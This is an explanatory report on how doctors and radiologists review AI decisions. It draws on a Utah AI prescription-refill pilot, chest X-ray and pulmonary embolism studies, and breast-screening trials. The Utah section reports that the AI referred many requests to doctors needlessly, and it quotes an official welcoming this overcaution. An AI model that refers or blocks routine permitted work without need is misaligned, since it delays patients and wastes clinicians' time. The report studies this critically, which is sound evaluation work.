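Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after about seven months. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests. The first doctor to check these recommendations agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the other 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed ones, and in all, at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommendations.

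For every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor questioned nine, and the second doctor agreed with the AI on about six of those. If we assume the second doctor was right, only about a third of the first doctor's objections were correct. Leaving aside the cost of the doctors' time, objections that are right this often reduce harm only if an unsuitable renewal is more than twice as bad as needlessly delaying a suitable one. This seems likely for a blood thinner and doubtful for vitamin D, and Doctronic's list includes both. The state could reasonably end full review for some drugs long before others.

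These figures are rough. The sample was small, and a request for more information does not prove that the AI was wrong. Errors that both the AI and the first doctor missed would not show up. The doctors also worked with Doctronic, though the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, says an independent evaluation has begun. The presentation also reports that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other.

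The AI passed the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and doctors judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious. About 87 in every 1,000 requests were therefore referred unnecessarily, each using a doctor's time and making a patient wait. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it is in no hurry to reduce it. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could use the doctors' judgements to tune the system to approve more requests. This is a good use of them, but Doctronic would presumably save money on doctors if the AI referred fewer patients. That is a reason to have outsiders check the judgements first.

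About three months into the pilot of AI prescription renewals, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence that patients were better off. Officials had planned to measure most benefits in later phases. While a doctor still approves every renewal, the pilot cannot show how much time patients and doctors would save without that step.

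It is also unclear how quickly the checks will taper. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the agreement requires doctors to check all of them. If the lower figure is right, checks in the first two phases would cover about 350 patients instead of 1,250, and finding no problems would rule out only those that affect more than about 0.9% of patients.

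Utah has approved other pilots. In one, run by Legion, a doctor also checks the first 250 requests, according to the Utah Department of Commerce, and the AI must pass a patient to a clinician if it detects signs such as suicidality or pregnancy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 two more companies, Nolla and August AI, had pilots, and two large health systems had signed on.

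Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an AI tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its list for safety reasons and hopes to add some later. A good record with tablets would be weak evidence about injections, so doctors should check every renewal for the new drugs, even if they have cut back to checking a sample for the old ones.

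## What happens when radiologists review AI readings of chest scans?

To judge whether human review is worthwhile, an office needs to know how much its reviewers improve on the system's decisions, and few offices know this. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured it unusually well for chest X-rays. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. This made it possible to measure what the AI added, what the history added, and how well radiologists combined the two.

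The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 model that estimates the probability of each of 14 findings from the image alone. Much better systems may exist now, so the experiment is evidence about how people combine a machine's reading with their own, not about what AI can currently do.

### The experiment

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's health system. Each radiologist read some with no other information, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the clinical history, and some with both. The history contained the referring doctor's notes, the patient's vital signs and any laboratory results. The AI was not given the history, so only the radiologists could use it.

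Most of the radiologists (159) read X-rays from 60 patients once each. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings let the researchers see how the AI changed a radiologist's opinion of the same X-ray.

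Radiologists stated a probability for each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad findings, airspace opacity (a white patch where the lung should be full of air) and abnormalities of the heart or the central part of the chest.

The experiment measured accuracy as agreement with a panel of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai in New York, who read every X-ray along with the patient's history. A finding counted as present if the average of the probabilities they gave it was above 50%. Agarwal and colleagues used a panel because many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors mostly order further tests for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious.

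By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. The best statistical combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's scored 0.88, so a radiologist who used the AI well could have scored higher than the AI alone.

The AI's lead depends on which panel is used as the standard. When the researchers used the participants' own average opinion, the AI was more accurate than only 43% to 48% of them, so it is uncertain whether the AI was better than a typical radiologist.

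### What the AI and the history added

When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their probabilities were 18.3% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the panel's. They also took about 4% longer. Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement, because offering some participants a $120 bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

The clinical history did reduce the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the panel's verdict, by 4.0%. This small gain may partly be an artefact of how people use probability scales. After the researchers adjusted for each radiologist's tendency to state probabilities that were too high or too low, the gain fell to about 1%, which could be chance.

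Other evidence on the value of clinical history is also mixed. *CheXthought* (2026) collected a large set of chest X-ray readings in which readers explained their reasoning. Using the clinical context helped on 29.4% of images, hurt on 26.7% and made no difference on the rest. It helped most with conditions that the referring doctor's note often names or strongly implies, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with known heart failure. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning what another doctor already suspects.

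The AI had no effect on average because the gains and losses it caused cancelled out. Seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was below 20%. Predictions between about 20% and 60% made them less accurate and led to more wrong decisions about follow-up. The AI also helped radiologists who would have been unsure on their own, but worsened the performance of those who would have been confident, usually correctly, that nothing was there.

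About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI. A hospital would struggle to identify them in advance, because neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted who would benefit.

### Counting the same evidence twice

It is odd that accurate information can make decisions worse, because an ideal reasoner could always disregard the AI and so would do no worse on average after seeing its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists changed their minds, to find out what they were doing wrong.

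The model uses odds instead of probabilities. A 20% chance of disease is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the patient has the disease than if she does not. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's reading) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

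An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own opinion (d), and the likelihood ratio would cover only what the AI's reading adds to what she already knows. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so they kept most of their own opinion but made little use of the AI's evidence, a pattern called automation neglect. For example, when a reading should have led them to multiply the odds by ten, they multiplied them by less than two.

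Automation neglect cannot explain the harm by itself. Someone who adjusts her assessment in the right direction, but by too little, still ends up closer to the right answer than she started. The researchers prove that if this is a person's only mistake, seeing the AI's prediction never makes her decisions worse.

The researchers think the harm occurred because radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own. Both readings come from the same X-ray, so a shadow that worries the radiologist will often raise the AI's estimate too. If she counts the AI's estimate as separate evidence, she counts the shadow twice.

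Suppose 15% of patients have a condition, about the average rate for the two findings in the experiment. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 30%. The AI's estimate is also 30%, based entirely on the same shadow. Its estimate adds no information, so 30% is still the right answer. But if she treats the AI's estimate as independent of her own, she will take it as raising the odds from 15:85 to 30:70, a factor of about 2.4, and multiply her own odds by the same factor, reaching 51%. With the weights estimated in the experiment, she would reach 37%.

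The follow-up decisions in the experiment implied that the median radiologist considered a missed finding about twice as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, follow-up is worthwhile when the probability that the finding is present is above 33%. The table counts a false alarm as one unit of harm and a missed finding as two.

| How she treats the AI's reading | Her final estimate | Follow-up? | Harm per 100 such patients |
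|---|---|---|---|
| As adding nothing new | 30% | No | 60 (30 missed findings) |
| As independent, with full weight | 51% | Yes | 70 (70 false alarms) |
| As independent, with the estimated weights | 37% | Yes | 70 (70 false alarms) |

Her own estimate was right and so was the AI's, but she made a worse decision with both than with either.

Overlapping evidence can also push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she had put the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI put it at 30% based on the same shadow. She should probably lower her estimate. But 30% is twice the usual rate of the condition, so if she treats the AI's estimate as separate evidence of disease, she will raise hers instead.

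Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the AI did harm where this mistake should matter. In 22.5% of readings, treating the AI as independent would move a radiologist in the wrong direction, and seeing the AI's prediction increased the average gap from the panel by 0.042, compared with an average gap of 0.22 across the whole experiment. In another 25.1%, the mistake would move her in the right direction and not too far, and the gap shrank by 0.095. In the remaining readings, where she might move too far, the gap grew by 0.032. These results fit the explanation well.

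The evidence for automation neglect is weaker because it depends on taking the radiologists' stated probabilities at face value. When the researchers recalibrated those probabilities, the estimated weights became nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI's evidence and 0.64 for the radiologist's own. The model in which radiologists ignore the overlap still fitted better than the alternatives. However, *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found automation neglect in a separate experiment where the AI gave recommendations in words instead of precise probabilities.

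If double counting is the main problem, the most accurate AI may not be the most useful one to show a radiologist. Alex Moehring, one of the experimenters, suggests in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that a slightly less accurate AI could improve the team's performance if it used information independent of what the radiologist sees.

### How AI advice can crowd out clinical history

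A white patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has had a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely if she has not. Radiologists can take this history into account, which is a large part of the case for having them review an AI that uses only the image. The case weakens if they pay less attention to the history once they have seen the AI's answer.

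*Does AI Crowd Out Context*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, reports an experiment that varied radiologists' access to AI predictions and clinical history. Without the AI, the history improved radiologists' readings most in the cases where it had the most to offer. When they saw the AI's prediction alongside the history, their readings in those cases instead moved further from a fully informed benchmark.

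Some of this loss is reasonable. If the AI makes the image easier to interpret, there is less doubt for the history to resolve. The researchers calculated how much less an ideal reasoner would gain from the history after seeing the AI's prediction. The radiologists' gain fell by about 2.6 times that amount.

The radiologists remained active but engaged less with the history, and their assessments stayed closer to the AI's. The loss appeared in both clear and ambiguous cases, and in every group of radiologists except the most skilled, so a hospital probably could not avoid it just by choosing which cases get AI advice.

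A radiologist can make this mistake and also show automation neglect. She may skip the patient's notes because she has the AI's number, yet move her estimate too little in response to that number.

Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that AI changed the average benefit of the patient's history. That average could still hide a loss of benefit in a minority of cases, just as the zero average effect of AI in their study hid a loss. If the history matters most in those cases, they are also where a hospital has most reason to pay for a person's knowledge of the patient.

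### Should the radiologist see the AI's answer?

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, a hospital may do better by choosing between the radiologist and the AI for each X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options: the AI decides alone, a radiologist decides without seeing the AI's prediction, or a radiologist decides after seeing it. The AI's prediction was free and a radiologist's reading cost $10, about what the researchers had paid. For each X-ray, the best option is the one with the lowest value of

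mV + C,

where m is the cost in dollars of a missed diagnosis, V is the expected harm from wrong decisions, measured in missed diagnoses, and C is the cost of the reading. This applies the earlier cost-benefit reasoning to a choice among three options. The hospital chooses using only the AI's estimate, which it has before anyone reads the X-ray.

The researchers did not know what a missed diagnosis costs, so they calculated the best policy for a wide range of possible costs. The table gives their results for airspace opacity. The last column shows what would happen if radiologists combined the evidence perfectly.

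| Cost of a missed diagnosis | Best policy for real radiologists | Best policy for ideal reasoners |
|---|---|---|
| Under $100 | The AI decides almost every case alone | The AI decides almost every case alone |
| Very high | Radiologists decide up to 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI decides the rest | Radiologists who see the AI's prediction decide most cases; at $10,000, the AI still decides 21% alone |

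If a missed diagnosis costs $100, a $10 reading is worthwhile only if it prevents harm equal to one missed diagnosis in every ten X-rays, which even a good reader would rarely achieve. Missing pneumonia or cancer surely costs far more than $100, so the second row is probably closer to real practice.

Even then, the AI should decide about half the cases alone. When its estimate was low, it was more accurate than radiologists, whether or not they had seen the estimate, so adding a radiologist's reading would have made the decision worse. When the AI was unsure, radiologists were more accurate, especially if they had not seen its estimate. Showing radiologists the estimate was therefore rarely the best choice, although this is how hospitals normally use such tools.

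The policy that minimised wrong decisions was more accurate than having an unaided radiologist read every X-ray, and it saved $4.90 per patient. A real hospital would probably save less. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but a radiologist checks for many in a single reading. If the AI rules out an opacity but a radiologist still has to look for a broken rib, the hospital pays for the reading anyway. Radiologists might also change how they read if they knew they were getting only the cases where the AI had low confidence.

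A more accurate AI would change how work is divided between AI and radiologist, but radiologists might still make errors when combining its readings with their own. In a 2026 study by Lemke and colleagues, AI made chest X-ray reading faster but not more accurate, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading but Not Accuracy*. Omnicuris (2026), which appears to describe the same study, reports that three of the five trainee radiologists became significantly faster, with median savings of about 6 to 17 seconds per X-ray. It adds that misleading markers easily swayed the junior trainees looking for faint lung nodules. Five trainees are too few to show how radiologists in general respond to newer AI.

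Pranav Rajpurkar, another of the experimenters, told Radiology Today in 2025 that the evidence of bias comes from relatively narrow tools, and that systems able to detect many conditions at once might "completely change this equation". He co-founded a company that develops such a system, so he would benefit if that were true.

### Blood clots in the lungs

In the X-ray experiment, no patient's treatment depended on the readings, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied radiologists at work in a large American hospital system. Between 2019 and 2022, the hospital system introduced an AI that checks CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. More than 30% of patients with an untreated embolism die, compared with fewer than 10% of those who receive proper treatment.

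When the AI detects a clot, it displays an alert and highlights the suspicious area. Radiologists agreed with 84% of these alerts, and with 97% of the readings in which the AI found nothing. They rejected nearly 30% of the alerts in the first year but only about 12% by the second. Perhaps they learned how reliable the AI was, or perhaps they began to defer to it too readily, which is called automation bias. The rate of disagreement doesn't show whether the radiologists or the AI were right, so we can't use it to choose between these explanations.

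To learn more about whether the radiologist or the AI was right, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. For some, the radiologist had overridden the AI on the first scan, diagnosing an embolism when the AI had found no clot. In 54% of these patients, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan.

The researchers say only that the figure suggests uncertainty about some of the diagnoses, and even that may be too strong. The figure does not show that more than half of the overrides were mistakes.

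More than 90% of patients with this kind of override had no second scan within 30 days. The published percentages imply that only 48 people did, and that 26 of them had a clear second scan. These patients were probably unusual, for example because they were not recovering or because their doctors doubted the diagnosis.

Treatment could also explain a clear second scan. Doctors normally give patients with an embolism anticoagulants, drugs that stop clots from growing while the body breaks them down. *Correlation between anticoagulant initiation time and thrombolysis at 30 days* (2025) found that clots had completely dissolved in 54.63% of patients after 30 days of this treatment. In *Feasibility of monitoring the resolution of acute pulmonary embolism* (2022), only about 10% of the original clots remained after a month. So even if all 48 overrides had been right, we might expect roughly half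 of the second scans to be clear. The comparison is rough because some patients had their second scan well before 30 days, giving clots less time to dissolve, but clots that the AI missed may have been small and quick to disappear.

In the hospital's own data, when the radiologist and the AI had both found a clot on the first scan, they both found one again on only 36% of second scans. This does not show that the other 64% of the original diagnoses were wrong, so the 54% figure is very weak evidence of how often the overrides were right.

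A better test is to have independent experts re-examine the original scans. Researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, did this in a study of 32,501 scans. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026), a trade press article, reports that the AI and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of scans. Specialists in chest imaging reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 89.8% of cases where the radiologist had reported a clot and the AI had not, and in 85.6% of cases where the radiologist had rejected the AI's alert.

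The radiologists were right in 88.7% of disagreements, according to Respiratory Therapy. They disagreed with the AI on about 22 of every 1,000 scans and were right in 19 or 20 of those cases and wrong in two or three, so their reports contained about 17 fewer errors per 1,000 scans than the AI's output. The AI missed 15% of the confirmed clots, which is a strong reason not to let it clear patients alone. Many of the missed clots were probably less dangerous, since agreement was highest for the acute and central clots that carry the greatest risk of death.

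The specialists in this study judged only disagreements between the radiologist and the AI, so errors that both made would not appear. The specialists may also have shared some of the radiologists' habits, and other hospitals and products may have different error rates. But about 89% of overrides were successful, so these problems would have to be large to bring the success rate below half.

The radiologists in the Northwell study may have done better than those in the X-ray experiment partly because they had something definite to check. A clot appears as a dark area inside a bright blood vessel, and the AI's alert shows where to look. A 40% probability of airspace opacity gives a radiologist no such detail to confirm or reject. This explanation is only a guess, because the experiment compared radiologists with and without the AI, while the Northwell study compared radiologists' reports with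 the AI's output.

Neither clot study shows whether patients are better off because radiologists have the AI. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, radiologists diagnosed an embolism on about 10% of scans before and after the AI arrived. The researchers describe mortality as roughly unchanged, but the share of patients who died within 30 days of their first scan rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, more than chance would easily explain. This is not good evidence that the AI did harm, because patients in the later period may have been sicker. That period included the Covid-19 pandemic, and the share of scans from emergency departments rose from 56% to 75%. These changes could also hide a benefit from the AI.

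## What happens when AI decides how many people read a mammogram?

The evidence on whether patients benefit is stronger in breast screening than in the blood-clot studies. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms (breast X-rays) and counted the cancers that appeared over the next two years.

European screening programmes normally use double reading, in which two radiologists examine each mammogram independently. If either suspects cancer, radiologists usually hold a consensus meeting to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. Double reading still misses many cancers. Germany's programme detected only about 70% of them between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Double reading also takes up a lot of radiologists' scarce time. They spend nearly all their reading time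 on healthy women, because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether an AI could pick out the mammograms that need a second reader (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Half the women had ordinary double reading. For the other half, an AI called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for its risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

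Radiologists could see the score from the start. If it was 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists switched on the marks only after reading the images themselves. They were told to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 29% more cancers. False positives hardly differed, at 772 with AI and 765 without. Finding more cancers does not always help, because some would never have harmed the woman. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. These are often more aggressive than cancers found at screening.

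The Lancet published the final results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
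| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity here is the share of these cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening cleared.

### Why 12% fewer interval cancers does not prove an improvement

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the trial does not show that AI lowered it. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%.

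The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The results are compatible with 35% fewer interval cancers, 18% more, or anything in between. Since 18% is inside the margin, AI-supported reading passed. It would have been shown to be superior only if the whole confidence interval had been below 1. In absolute terms, the range is from 0.70 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women to 0.28 more, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

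ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) nevertheless presents the 12% as an established reduction. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* more accurately calls it nonsignificant. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time.

Choosing the margin is a value judgement. A 20% margin means accepting the risk of up to about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women to save radiologists' time. With a 15% margin, the same results would have failed the test.

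A larger trial could settle the matter. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England launched one in November 2026 that is due to include nearly 700,000 women. If a trial of that size split women evenly and found the same 12% gap at similar cancer rates, the range would narrow to roughly 0.78 to 0.99, barely enough to show superiority.

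The higher sensitivity in MASAI is less likely to be chance, but it is harder to interpret. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer interval cancers followed. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so unless the difference is due to chance, most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening round or never. Sensitivity rises when screening finds a dangerous cancer a round early, which may save a woman's life. It also rises when screening finds a cancer that would never have troubled her, which doctors call overdiagnosis and which leads to needless treatment.

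The types of cancer found are mildly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had no more low-grade in situ cancers in the milk ducts than the other group. The next screening round should provide more evidence, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group then if they caught some early in this round.

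### What MASAI leaves open

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial. No group of women was screened by AI alone, so the trial cannot show what the first reader contributes. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the trial does not support replacing radiologists with AI.

It also changed two things at once. About 92% of women in the AI group had one reader instead of two, and that reader was given a risk score and, for the more suspicious examinations, marks on the image. The combination did at least acceptably well, but the results don't show how many cancers a second reader would have caught or how many were found because of the AI's help. Separating the two effects would take another group of women, such as one with two readers who both had the AI.

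Radiologists did a lot to keep recalls down. Despite their instructions, they recalled only 39% of the women whom the AI put at the very highest risk. If the programme had recalled everyone who scored 10, it would have recalled at least 7% of women instead of 2%. An AI working alone could use a stricter cut-off, but MASAI did not test one.

The readers also considered symptoms that women had reported, which the AI did not take into account. These symptoms were the reason for 169 of the 1,110 recalls in the AI group. A programme that left some mammograms to the AI alone would need another way to get a woman with a lump to a doctor.

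### Three other ways to divide the work

Germany's PRAIM study kept both human readers and used AI to check their work (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study replaced one reader with AI (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Under the AI strategy in Spain's AITIC trial, the AI cleared low-risk mammograms without a radiologist reading them. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises the trial, which was published in March 2026.

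| | Recall rate, with AI and without | Radiologists' readings | Missed cancers, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI: one reader for most women | 2.1% and 1.9% | 44% fewer | 82 and 93 interval cancers |
| PRAIM: two readers and an AI alert | 3.7% and 3.8% | No planned reduction | Interval cancers not reported |
| ScreenTrustCAD: AI and one radiologist | 2.8% and 2.9% | 50% fewer | 8 and 19 |
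| ScreenTrustCAD: AI as the only first-stage reader | 1.5% and 2.9% | None at the first stage | 23 and 19 |
| AITIC: AI clears low-risk mammograms | 5.5% and 4.8% | 64% fewer | 24 and 54 |

For ScreenTrustCAD and AITIC, the last column counts only cancers that another method of reading the same mammograms caught, so it excludes cancers that every method missed.

The rows can't fairly be ranked against each other, because even without AI, radiologists recalled 4.8% of women in AITIC but only 1.9% in MASAI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average effect for MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study, but advises against using that average because the three studies were designed to answer different questions.

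### An alert when a radiologist dismisses a scan

In PRAIM, an AI made by the company Vara tagged the least suspicious 57% of mammograms as normal. It also picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but alerted radiologists only if they judged one of these unsuspicious. The alert showed the area of concern and prompted them to look again. Radiologists therefore formed their own opinion of these mammograms before they saw the AI's, unlike those in the chest X-ray experiment who combined the two badly.

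Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the recalls found cancer, compared with about 15% in the whole study. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, but the other radiologist might have flagged some of them anyway. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

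The overall comparison is weaker than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used Vara's software to read the mammograms it had tagged normal, then switched to another program for the harder ones. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that AI raised detection from 5.7 to 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women and slightly lowered recalls. The estimated drop in recalls depends on the adjustment, since the unadjusted rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Some of the researchers also worked for Vara. In situ cancers made up about 60% of the estimated increase in detection, which makes overdiagnosis a bigger worry than in MASAI.

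PRAIM is more useful for showing what people find when they read mammograms that an AI would clear. In the AI group, the AI tagged 154,891 mammograms as normal. Radiologists recalled 1,905 of the women with these mammograms and found 20 cancers, or one for every 95 recalls. A reading took 39 seconds on average, so reading each of these mammograms just once would take about 84 hours per cancer found.

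Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms the AI tagged as normal. Recalls would have been 15% lower than with standard double reading, and cancer detection would still have been almost 17% higher. Radiologists would have done 57% fewer readings but saved only about 45% of their reading time, because they already read the tagged mammograms faster than the others.

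### What each reader adds

ScreenTrustCAD comes closest to measuring the first reader's contribution. At a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI each assessed 55,581 mammograms without seeing one another's results. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. Dembrower and colleagues could therefore work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found in the same women.

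With the AI as the only first-stage reader, the hospital would have found 246 cancers and recalled 861 women. Adding one radiologist would have found 15 more cancers and led to 695 more recalls. Adding a second would have found another eight and led to 160 more recalls. That is one extra cancer for every 3,700 readings by the first radiologist and one for every 6,900 by the second.

Even the "AI alone" version relied heavily on radiologists, who discussed the 3,162 mammograms the AI flagged and dismissed 2,301 of them. During these discussions, they knew whether their colleagues had flagged the same images. They wouldn't have that information if the AI did all the first readings, so they might recall more women or miss more cancers. And because every woman had all three readings, the study can't be used to compare how many interval cancers each combination would leave.

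Replacing one radiologist with AI saved more than 55,000 readings, while the number of discussions rose only from 4,104 to 4,972. The effect varies, though. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies, most of them simulations on old mammograms. Using AI to sort mammograms lowered recalls by 11% on average, but using it to replace one reader had no consistent effect on recalls and may simply move work to the people who settle disagreements.

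### Mammograms that nobody reads

AITIC tested automatic clearance on 31,301 women screened in Córdoba between March 2022 and January 2024. Under the AI strategy, Transpara cleared everyone with a score of 1 to 7, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's help. Every examination also went through ordinary double reading separately, so the women did not have to depend on the AI.

The AI strategy found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for double reading. Recalls rose by 14.8% in relative terms. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate was non-inferior, but it cannot have been, because the increase was well outside the trial's 5% margin.

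Clearing a mammogram can't detect a cancer or cause a recall, so the extra cancers and recalls must have come from the mammograms that radiologists read with AI support. To judge clearance itself, we need to look at the 19,917 examinations that the AI cleared. Double reading found 11 cancers among them, about one per 1,800 examinations.

Finding those 11 cancers took almost 40,000 readings. At $10 a reading, the price in the chest X-ray study, that comes to about $36,000 per cancer, not including the cost of false alarms. Whether this is too much depends on what happens to a woman whose cancer goes unnoticed for another two years, which the trial could not measure.

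Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. Based on Allegretto's workload figures for each type of scan, the AI missed about one cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans and one per 5,400 cleared ordinary mammograms. The second rate is based on only two cancers, but the difference suggests that a programme should test AI clearance separately for each type of scan.

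### Why screening suits selective review

Breast cancer is rare among women who attend screening, so most reviews have nothing to correct and can only produce a false alarm. To choose which reviews to drop, a programme also needs an AI that can tell which examinations are likely to contain cancer. In AITIC, the cleared group contained 64% of the examinations but only 11 of the 252 known cancers. A score unrelated to risk would have put about 160 there. With a score as informative as AITIC's, a programme can apply the rule for referring cases to people and drop the reviews least likely to help.

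Screening also lets researchers judge radiologists and AI by the same standard, a pathologist's examination of biopsy tissue. With chest X-rays, they had to score the AI against other radiologists' opinions. But only some of the women whom radiologists recall have a biopsy, which creates a problem of selective labels.

Follow-up can reveal some screening mistakes. If screening wrongly clears a woman, her cancer may later appear in a cancer registry, whether a radiologist or an AI missed it. Bail courts and benefits agencies have no such record of their mistakes. But registries are slow, and they don't show which women had cancers that never needed treatment.

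Random checks are a poor substitute when errors are this rare. If one cleared mammogram in 1,800 contains a cancer, a sample of 950 will probably contain none. A programme can get an earlier warning by watching how the AI's scores are distributed. The makers of Transpara had set it to give about 10% of examinations the top score, but in MASAI only 7% got it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers ran Google's mammography AI at 12 screening sites without letting it affect care, the mammograms differed enough from earlier ones to require new cut-offs. A programme that lets AI clear mammograms unread would need to check for such shifts from the first week, long before the first interval cancers could reveal them.

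## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps them catch more?

In Germany's PRAIM study, radiologists formed their own opinion of a mammogram before seeing any alert from the AI. Most reviewers instead see the system's answer when they open a case, then confirm or change it. They miss errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

### A wrong label that seems to come true

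In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI's mistake as evidence of it accumulated. In their first experiment, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. The labels didn't predict who would benefit from the drug, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it.

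The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated, from 0 to 100, how well it worked. Their average ratings were 70 for the "sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating was 50 for both groups.

When physicians followed the AI's labels, the labels looked accurate. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the patients labeled sensitive would recover, compared with 48% of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. To discover the mistake, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups or withhold the drug from some patients labeled sensitive. On average, physicians left only about three of those 30 patients untreated.

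But physicians also trusted the labels when this could not happen. In a second experiment, 118 physicians tested a useless drug. With or without it, 70% of patients recovered, both among those labeled sensitive to the drug and among the others. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the patients labeled sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 for the first group and 47 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

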